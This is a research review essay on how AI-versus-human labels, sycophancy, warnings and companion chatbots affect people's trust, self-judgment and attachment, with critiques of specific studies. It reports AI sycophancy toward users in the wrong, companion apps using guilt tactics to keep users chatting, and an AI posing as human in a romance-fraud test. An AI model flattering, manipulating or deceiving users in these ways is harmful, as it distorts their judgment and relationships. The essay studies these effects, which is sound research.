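The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, paired some of them with each other, and had one person in each pair argue for an assigned answer. The rest talked to GPT-5, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. These figures include conversations in which they had agreed with the adviser from the start. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed, about 71% of participants advised by the AI switched to its answer, compared with about 48% of those advised by a human.

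The experiment didn't label the advisor as human or AI, so this result may not be algorithm appreciation, although it resembles it. The instructions in both groups mentioned only "an advisor", and participants had to guess which kind they had. Of those who had talked to the AI, 94% thought their advisor was an AI, as did 53% of those who had talked to a human. The two groups therefore differed in both what they read and what they believed about its source.

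The AI and human advisers wrote very different messages. The AI's were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. When arguing for a true answer, the AI made false statements in about 5% of conversations and the humans in 35%, claiming for instance that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The humans conceded in 6.4% of conversations and the AI in none.

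A rough calculation suggests that belief can't explain the whole gap. The share of participants who thought they were talking to an AI differed by 41 percentage points between the groups. For belief alone to produce the 23-point gap on the final question, thinking that an adviser was an AI would have to make people about 56 points more likely to follow its advice (23 / 0.41). Among participants with a human adviser, those who suspected an AI and those who didn't differed by only 4 points in how often they followed the advice, give or take about 18 points. But the experimenters did not assign these beliefs at random and asked about them only at the end, so belief could still have a smaller effect in either direction.

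To measure this, researchers would need a crossed design with each of its four groups split again between right and wrong advice, making eight groups. The important comparison would be between the label's effect on how often people follow wrong advice and its effect on how often they follow right advice. If an AI label reduced both equally, people would be relying on the AI less without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

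Running those groups in live chat would be difficult, because almost everyone recognized GPT-5. Making it write briefly and slowly enough to pass for a stranger would also remove some of what made it persuasive. It would be simpler to save the arguments that both kinds of adviser produced and show each one to new participants under either label. But this would lose the back-and-forth, and conversations persuaded far more people than hints did.

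In the fourth experiment, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people on the final question, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right only half the time. For humans the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, so that past accuracy tells them more about the next answer. In that case the AI label itself would make a good record help more and a bad one hurt more, as Dietvorst and colleagues' result with erring algorithms would also suggest. Alternatively, human advisers may have benefited less from a good record because they explained right answers badly. The same design, with identical explanations and records under both labels, would separate these possibilities.

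### Beliefs about what the AI is like

People who all know they are dealing with an AI can still hold different beliefs about it. In a 2023 study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes told each of 310 people that a mental health support chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Some participants talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3 and others to a much simpler program in the style of ELIZA, but the descriptions did not reflect any difference in the chatbot. Participants who thought the chatbot was caring also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. The descriptions had a larger effect with GPT-3.

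Most people who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but fewer than half of those told that it was manipulative did. The results for people who *perceived* a caring motive therefore partly reflect self-selection, since people who enjoyed the conversation had good reason to conclude that the chatbot meant well. The experiment also measured opinions of the chatbot, not whether anyone acted on what it said. Even so, it found signs that users and the chatbot reinforced the initial belief as they talked, which an experiment with fixed text would have missed.

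Other researchers removed the AI altogether. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), Thomas Kosch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles, sometimes with a sham AI that was described as adapting the task to them but did nothing. People expected to do better with it, and still thought so after using it. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation may arise because good puzzle-solvers expect to do well.

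A later experiment suggests that such expectations are hard to lower. Agnes Kloft and colleagues (2024) told some participants that an AI would help them pick out letters on a screen and told others that it would make them worse at it. As before, there was no AI. Both groups expected to do well with the sham system, and a second study confirmed that the negative description did not change expectations.

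Participants in these experiments received no advice, so the experiments could not measure overreliance. But they suggest why a label or a general warning might fail to prevent it. If people already think highly of AI and discount unflattering descriptions of it, telling them that an adviser may be wrong will have less effect than showing them when it was wrong.

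## Does sycophancy depend on who people think is flattering them?

In the experiments on wrong answers, the adviser misled people by contradicting them. An AI can also mislead people through *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with or validate users even when they are wrong. When a person flatters us, we can ask what they want. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that an AI has no self-interest in the ordinary sense, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) says users generally don't see an AI's praise as strategic. An AI label might therefore make flattery more effective by removing a reason for suspicion, or it might make flattery less effective, because sympathy feels weaker when people think it comes from an AI.

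In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Compared with the group that got generic feedback, the flattered group felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more, even though they knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they did. Fogg and Nass concluded that a computer's flattery can have the same general effects as a person's. But nobody in their experiment received flattery from a person, so the comparison rests on earlier studies of human flattery.

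### The same verdict from a person or an AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly varied the stated source of the responses people read. They first found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, then ran three experiments on how such affirmation affects people. In the second, Study 2b, 801 Americans each read about one of four quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and imagined being the person who had posted it. Forum users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had given the opposite verdict.

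Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, used GPT-4o's own reply as the sycophantic version. For the critical version, they had GPT-4o rewrite that reply using a human commenter's arguments but keeping the original style. In Study 2b, they told participants that the reply came from either another person or an AI, independently of which version the participants read.

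An AI wrote all the replies, so the experiment can show whether the same flattery works better when it is labeled as human-written, but not whether people write more effective flattery than an AI does.

Participants rated how much they had been in the right and whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows the effects in points on scales of roughly seven points.

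| Outcome | Sycophantic reply instead of critical | Human label instead of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Being in the right** | +1.55 | not significant |
| **Willingness to repair the conflict** | −1.04 | not significant |
| **Quality of the reply** | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| **Trust in the responder's ability** | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| **Trust in the responder's morals** | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| **Likelihood of returning** | +0.96 | +0.67 |

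Labeling a reply as human-written raised moral trust more than making it sycophantic did, but the label had no detectable effect on how participants judged their own behavior. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people are just as susceptible to sycophancy when they know an AI wrote it.

Neither the average effect of the label nor its interaction with the verdict was significant. The interaction is the better test. If people listened more to a human, the human label should make them feel more in the right after a sycophantic reply and less in the right after a critical one, and these changes would cancel out in the average.

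The article does not report the size of the interaction, but its other figures allow an estimate. The effect of 1.55 seems to apply to only one label, because its margin of error is as wide as half the sample would produce. The average across both labels was 1.53, so the effects under the two labels must have been nearly identical. The margin of error for the difference between them would be about half a point either way. This rules out the idea that people simply ignore flattery from an AI, but the experiment could easily have missed a label effect that changed sycophancy's influence by a quarter.

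Some participants may also have doubted the human label because the replies kept GPT-4o's style, and this doubt would have weakened any effect of the label. The differences in trust show that many participants noticed the label, but not how many believed it.

Study 2b also compared the AI with a human whom readers had little reason to suspect. A stranger in an online study wants nothing from the reader, whereas a salesperson or a junior colleague might. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that people flatter each other too, and that online comments may not reflect real social life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, and that people closer to the advice-seeker might respond differently. The exchange was about how often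 humans flatter, but the flatterer's relationship to the reader could also matter when testing the effect of a human label. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI's flattery has more influence than the same words from a human with an obvious motive.

### Imagined and real quarrels

People who imagine a quarrel have nothing to lose by admitting fault. Participants in Study 2b may have treated the reply as information about a story and inferred how its main character would feel. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that people may be more sensitive to signs of sycophancy when someone else is being flattered. Labeling the reply as human or AI might also matter more to someone with a real grievance, who may care a lot about whether another person takes their side.

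In their third experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. Participants who talked to a sycophantic version felt 1.03 points more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the conflict. So sycophancy also affects how people judge their own behavior, though less than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have responded differently to a supposed human.

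None of the three experiments included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried to write one, readers often took it as implicit approval. In the live chat, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 1.03-point gap therefore combines the effect of being told one is right with that of being told one is wrong, and criticism may account for much of it.

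Two later studies suggest that the choice of comparison matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a neutral AI by having a second model remove validating language from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this AI or a sycophantic one. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes are related to feeling in the right but distinct from it, so the result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. But it suggests that comparing flattery with criticism overstates the effect of flattery itself.

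In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) added a group that didn't talk to an AI. Their 1,500 participants said which way they leaned, then made decisions in areas such as investing and sharing money. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, yet on average it moved people's choices away from that leaning. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, but it still didn't push people significantly further toward their leaning than no chat did. Sycophancy changed what people chose, but the useful information in the replies apparently outweighed it. People who want to hear that a breakup wasn't their fault may be less open to such information than people choosing a portfolio.

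Conlon and Schwardmann observed real choices, whereas Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people what they ought to do. People can agree that they should apologize and still not do it. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior when they had participants who imagined a quarrel write a message to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This supports the ratings, although the recipients were imaginary and nobody had to send the message.

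### Does an AI seem more objective?

In Study 2b, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the responder was more objective. The interaction coefficients were 0.72 for people's belief that they were in the right and −0.52 for their willingness to repair the conflict. Cheng and colleagues wrote in their reply to Meng that perceptions of objectivity "make sycophancy more pernicious". If so, an AI label could do harm that doesn't show up in trust ratings, because people often think of machines as impartial.

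The researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so accepting a reply may have led people to rate the responder as objective, rather than the reverse. People tend to call a judgment objective when they agree with it. Those who accept a sycophantic reply will feel in the right, those who accept a critical reply will feel in the wrong, and both groups will call the responder objective. The two replies will then appear to differ more in their effect among people who gave high objectivity ratings, even if perceived objectivity influenced no one. To test this, researchers would have to describe the same responder as impartial to some participants and as biased to others.

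The null result in Study 2b could reflect two effects that cancel out, if an AI label makes people trust a reply less but also makes it seem more impartial. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people liked a humanlike AI more but followed a robotic one more, including on a moral question about an undercharged restaurant bill. The researcher attributes this to a tendency to see machines as objective. But those agents were all AIs that differed in manner, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer, more human style did not change how much a reply influenced people's judgment of themselves.

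Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective, and interprets this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The sycophantic replies did sound measured. Asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model answered that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. But equal ratings don't show that participants missed the flattery. The critical AI was instructed to condemn the user, so participants may have seen both AIs as somewhat biased.

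### Warnings about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested whether people can resist sycophancy when they know about it. Its 2,610 participants talked to GPT-4o about a real conflict, and the model was instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

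The plain AI banner had no detectable effect, but the group without a banner probably also knew that their partner was an AI. The questionnaire called their partner "the AI chatbot". Study 2b is better evidence on whether that belief matters, since it labeled the partner as human for half the participants.

The two warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, the wish to use it again by 0.15 and 0.11, and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 each. They did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right (−0.08 and −0.09) or how willing they were to repair the conflict (+0.06 and −0.01). The researchers describe this as a gap between perception and influence, and caution that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

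The evidence for that gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings' effects on feeling in the right were nearly as large as their effect on objectivity. Only one of the two outcomes showed a significant effect, but the difference between −0.11 and −0.09 is far too small to mean anything. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if its 95% interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, both warnings' intervals include reductions of 0.19 or 0.20, so the results are inconclusive by this rule. For willingness to repair the conflict, only the stronger warning counts as ineffective.

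An improvement of 0.15 standard deviations would also be worth having. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, judging by the reported intervals, people who talked to the sycophantic AI differed from those who talked to the critical one by about 0.6 standard deviations on feeling in the right and 0.26 on willingness to repair. A warning that shifted both by 0.15 would undo about a quarter of the first gap and more than half of the second. The results make it unlikely that a banner removes most of sycophancy's effect on how right people feel, but it could still reduce that effect by a useful amount.

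The experiment also had no group with a non-sycophantic chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much sycophancy would influence people without a warning. It probably had some influence, because the chatbot and questions closely followed those of the earlier live chat. A comparison group would also have shown whether warnings make people reject an AI's agreement when they are in the right.

### Why trust can fall while influence stays

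Study 2b gives stronger evidence than the warnings do that trust can change without a matching change in influence. The label changed moral trust by more than a point, but sycophancy's effect on how much people felt they were in the right was about the same under both labels.

One explanation from the warning study is that sycophancy works by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling the warnings did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people valued this feeling. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best rather than that it gave the most useful advice. But this explanation fits Study 2b less well, because Yin and colleagues found that an AI label makes people feel less heard. If influence depended mainly on feeling understood, sycophancy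 should have worked less well under the AI label. Perhaps participants who only imagined a quarrel had little need to feel understood.

Another possible explanation is that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves, as Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta concluded from research on insincere flattery. They gave people an advertisement for a new department store that praised readers' sense of style. Most readers recognized that the store was flattering them to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. They discounted the praise when asked for a considered opinion, but their immediate attitudes to the store were more favorable and better predicted whether they expected to shop there. The effect was stronger after people had written about something they wanted to change in themselves, and weaker after they had written about a trait they valued.

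The analogy is only partial, because the flattered readers came to like the store, which corresponds to liking the chatbot, whereas sycophancy does harm through what people come to believe about themselves. The underlying motive could apply to both, since people like being told they did nothing wrong, whoever says it. If so, sycophancy should influence people most when they feel guilty about a quarrel. Researchers could test this by measuring guilt before the chat.

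The warning study also suggests that people may accept that flattery affects others but not themselves, or that a warning may make them think they now understand the system and can safely rely on it. Either could explain why a banner fails, but not the result of Study 2b, where nobody received a warning.

A simpler explanation is that readers judge the reasons in a reply on their merits, as they may have done with the policy messages. But Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and a reader who distrusts the writer still doesn't know what the other person would have said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that one-sided evidence can mislead even without flattery. Participants tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers. Some were helped by an ordinary chatbot,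 which tended to give examples that fitted what the user already suspected. Others saw random examples that fitted the rule, and 29.5% of them found it, nearly five times the share in the chatbot group.

This explanation seems the most promising because it accounts for both the label result and the warnings, but the experiments don't test it directly. Researchers could test it by adding the other person's point of view to a sycophantic reply while keeping its verdict and praise. If omitting that point of view matters most, much of the reply's influence should disappear.

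Knowledge about AI can nevertheless make people harder to influence, as Orchinik and Rand found with their warnings about political persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that about 15 minutes of role-playing a language model in training also made people harder to persuade. The exercise did not change their trust in AI, nor did that trust predict how far an AI persuaded them. Trust ratings can therefore miss a fall in influence, as well as suggest one that hasn't happened.

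Warnings may work better in politics because people usually want to defend their opinions when a chatbot argues against them. A sycophantic chatbot supports their opinions, so even someone who remembers the warning has little reason to use it. Changing the chatbot's replies doesn't depend on the user wanting to resist. The Stanford researchers found that having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

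## What can these designs say about emotional attachment and dependence?

Wanting to use a flattering chatbot again after one conversation is very different from needing it. *Attachment* is an emotional bond with a particular partner whom one turns to for comfort and would miss. *Emotional dependence* is a need for that partner so strong that being without them is distressing. People can be attached to a friend or a dog without harm, so attachment to an AI is a problem only if it leaves people worse off, for example by replacing their contact with others.

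According to attachment theory, which *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies to chatbots, people become attached to partners who seem safe and reliable. A chatbot that answers at any hour and never gets annoyed may seem both, even to someone who knows it is a machine.

### Measuring a bond

The most direct measure is *separation distress*, or how upset people are when they can't talk to their partner. In a four-week trial from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), participants reported every week how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) asks whether people fear losing their emotional connection with an AI and whether it is indispensable to their emotional life.

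Scales of *problematic use* come from research on digital technology and measure compulsive use that harms health, mood or relationships. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every evening could score low on such a scale and still be heartbroken if the service closed. Fang, Liu and colleagues therefore measured dependence and problematic use separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They also measured loneliness separately from contact with family and friends, since people can feel lonely in company.

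Hours of use are easy to record but hard to interpret. Someone may have a long session because they are attached, bored or writing a novel, or because the app makes it hard to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt appeals, which increased engagement.

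Most experiments that vary the label last minutes, or an hour at most. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. A short experiment can therefore measure first impressions, such as the closeness in the study by Kleinert and colleagues, but not whether they lead to attachment.

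### What the longer trials varied

Fang and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

The first version of their paper reported that voice users became slightly less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But voice also made people chat longer: 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text. Holding time constant therefore compares an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, who may be more dependent for other reasons. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

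People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how much time to spend, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether average changes over the month came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

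Kirk and colleagues instead varied the AI's behavior with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it writes. Scaling the vector changed how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five vector strengths for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the AI could remember earlier chats.

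At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions caused 6 points more separation distress over the month, and this difference grew. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effects, while the most intense version put some people off.

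Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as it does in addiction. The evidence for a growing bond is weaker than that comparison suggests. Distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so the approaching end may explain much of the increase. The researchers also classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that this share was about 4 percentage points higher with a relationship-seeking AI than with a relationship-avoiding one. However, they used a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and sorting people by whether their ratings rose or fell will put some into this group by chance.

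At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Some may just have been polite, but people who had talked to the AI for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it once. Those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress (65.6 against 35.9). However, relationship-seeking AI did not significantly increase goodbyes overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

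The bond did not measurably improve or harm mental health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A larger average effect within a month is therefore unlikely, but this is much weaker evidence about effects over a year or in a vulnerable minority.

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose shorter sycophancy experiments are described above, also ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans. They assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

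By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. This suggests that an AI can make human company less satisfying before it replaces any of it. The comparison shows that sycophancy made a difference, but because the no-AI group didn't complete the weekly surveys, it can't show whether people would have been happier without an AI.

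Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the sycophantic AI made people feel almost as well understood as other people did. The gap between AI and other people was 0.13 points for the sycophantic AI and 0.56 for the neutral AI. This is plausible, but they did not directly control how understood people felt. Someone who had quarrelled with a friend that week might have felt both less understood by people and less satisfied with them.

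Two more trials compared using a chatbot with other activities. In one, people used the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. In the other, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

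| Trial | Length | What the researchers varied | What participants were told about their partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | text or voice, topic | it is an AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | relationship-seeking, topic, memory | it is an AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | style of AI, or no AI | it is an AI |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | it is an AI |
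| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | student, AI or journal | the true source |

None of these trials varied whom participants believed they were talking to separately from whom or what they were actually talking to. The first three measure how much an AI's behavior or medium matters when participants know it is an AI. The study of students changed the words and the label together, so the benefit of texting a peer could have come from what the peer wrote, from knowing that the peer was real, or from the prospect of meeting on campus.

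### A week with two supposed humans

One week-long study separated the effect of the words from the effect of the label, but only for partners labelled as human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could take over the trust-building stage of romance fraud, in which criminals befriend victims for weeks before asking for money. They told 22 participants that they would text with two people for a week. In fact, one partner was a trained human operator and the other was an AI posing as a human.

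Participants trusted the AI more, felt more connected to it and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner recommended a harmless app, and participants were more likely to install the one the AI suggested. One participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

Participants believed both partners were human, so the comparison measures a content effect under a human label. Content here includes everything the AI did in the conversation, such as showing steady interest and getting back in touch after a silence. The result is relevant to fraud, where the victim doesn't know they are talking to an AI. It can't show how attached people would become to the same AI if they knew it was one. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI's advantage was close to zero under an AI label.

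The study was also small, and the two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the difference in installations. The study measured trust and connection after a week, not distress at separation. Some participants had briefly suspected the AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified it after learning that one partner was an AI. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some participants may have had doubts that they didn't mention. If so, they trusted the AI without fully believing that it was human.

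### Bonds with an AI that people know is an AI

People don't need to believe that a chatbot is human to become attached to it. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and many were still sad when the conversations ended. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users' conversations mattered to them emotionally even though they knew their partner was artificial. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. They found that 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", although only 12% had named companionship as their main reason for using the service.

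This evidence shows that people can form a bond without believing they are talking to a human, but not whether that belief would affect the bond's strength, because none of these users held it. Users might have become more attached to the same companion if it had been labeled human, or less attached if the label had made them fear being judged.

People who know their partner is an AI can also have different beliefs about what an AI is. The relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial moved people 14 points along a 100-point scale from seeing the AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. They also increased belief that AI is really conscious by 5 points. A single conversation had no effect on this belief a month later. So over several weeks, what an AI writes can change what people believe about it, even if they never think it is human. An experimenter who asks only whether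 the partner was a human or an AI would miss this change.

### Why surveys can't show that companions cause loneliness

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots this way. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests one explanation in its headline, but the survey fits at least two others. Loneliness may lead people to seek a companion, which may even help them, though not enough to bring their well-being up to other people's. Or a divorce or illness may have led to both the loneliness and the chatbot use. In the same survey, more intensive use of chatbots in general was associated with higher well-being, but this doesn't prove that heavy use makes people happy.

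Following the same people over time helps, because a cause has to come before its effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Both directions are possible, and the results depend on how loneliness is measured. Even a clear order in time would not rule out a third cause, such as a relationship that slowly falls apart and leads someone first to a chatbot and then to isolation.

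Surveys of companion users also can't isolate the effect of the label, since all the users talk to an AI and nearly all know it. If companions do make people lonelier, the surveys can't show whether the cause is what the companions write, users' knowledge that they aren't talking to a person, or time spent with companions instead of friends.

### Reminders that the partner is an AI

Some lawmakers want companion chatbots to tell users repeatedly that they are not human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law that October, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the company must clearly state that it isn't. For users it knows to be minors, the company must always disclose that they are talking to an AI. By default,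 it must also remind these users at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have required reminders for every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. New York did adopt a three-hour rule for all users. Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Michigan State University media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, that New York's reminder must also say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion".

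Few of the people in the trials would have seen a three-hour reminder. The heaviest user in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day, and the participants who became attached in Kirk and colleagues' trial usually talked for five to ten minutes at a time. If the three hours have to be continuous, the rule applies to very long sessions but not to the short daily chats through which some people form a bond.

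The case for reminders is that people will be less likely to depend too much on a chatbot if they keep in mind that it isn't human. Users who know this may still lose sight of it when they are absorbed, just as subjects in Green and Wei-Haas's study sometimes forgot that the banking system wasn't real. An AI label also makes a single supportive message feel less like a connection, so repeated reminders might keep a bond from deepening. California's reminder also suggests taking a break, which could help regardless of what users believe.

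Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, criticized these rules in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that people who feel close to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. Reminders might even strengthen the bond, because people reminded that no human will judge them may confide more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

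They also worry that reminders could hurt people who have nobody else. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt like having no one else. A reminder may mainly draw such a person's attention to their isolation, and Campos-Castillo told Higley that it might even increase suicidal thoughts. The two researchers still consider reminders useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

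The argument that users already know their companion is artificial is strong against the idea that reminders work by correcting a mistake, but weaker against the idea that they work by drawing attention to a known fact. If a reminder can sadden a user who already knows this, it can affect people without telling them anything new, and it might make them less attached in the same way. A user could even become both sadder and less attached. The claim that reminders make people confide more is also uncertain, since experiments on how the AI label affects self-disclosure have found effects in both directions.

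The closest direct test is the plain AI banner in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The banner did not detectably change how understood and cared for people felt, or how likely they were to use the chatbot again. With about 650 people per group, the study could have missed effects of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Participants had no existing bond with the chatbot, the study did not measure attachment or sadness, and people may ignore a constant banner more easily than a message that interrupts them. So this test gives little support to the hope that reminders protect people or to the fear that they cause distress.

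### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the effect of reminders by randomly assigning people to one of four groups and having them all use the same companion for a month or more. One group would get a message that the companion is an AI, another a suggestion to take a break, a third both, and a fourth a neutral interruption of the same length. Comparing these groups would separate the effect of the identity message from that of being interrupted. The companion should not receive the message, because it might comment on it or comfort the user, which would change the replies as well.

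Participants would report separation distress, loneliness and contact with others every week, and again some weeks after the trial. They should also be free to decide how much to chat, because assigned daily sessions would hide changes in use. The trial would need to include existing companion users and isolated people, since critics worry about them most. It would also need close monitoring and a rule for stopping early if reminders seemed to distress these participants.

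Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of sycophancy's effect on social satisfaction, researchers need roughly 400 people per group. For an effect of 0.1, they need about 1,600 per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effect of reminders on isolated people and their effect on everyone else would require about 3,200 people in total to compare two groups, even if half of them were isolated.

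In a study lasting weeks, it is harder to vary whether people believe they are talking to an AI, because this seems to require letting people grow close to a person who doesn't exist. Gressel and colleagues limited their study to seven days partly for this reason. The conversations would also diverge over time, and scripts wouldn't be a useful fix, because hardly anyone would form a bond with a partner who ignored what they said for a month.

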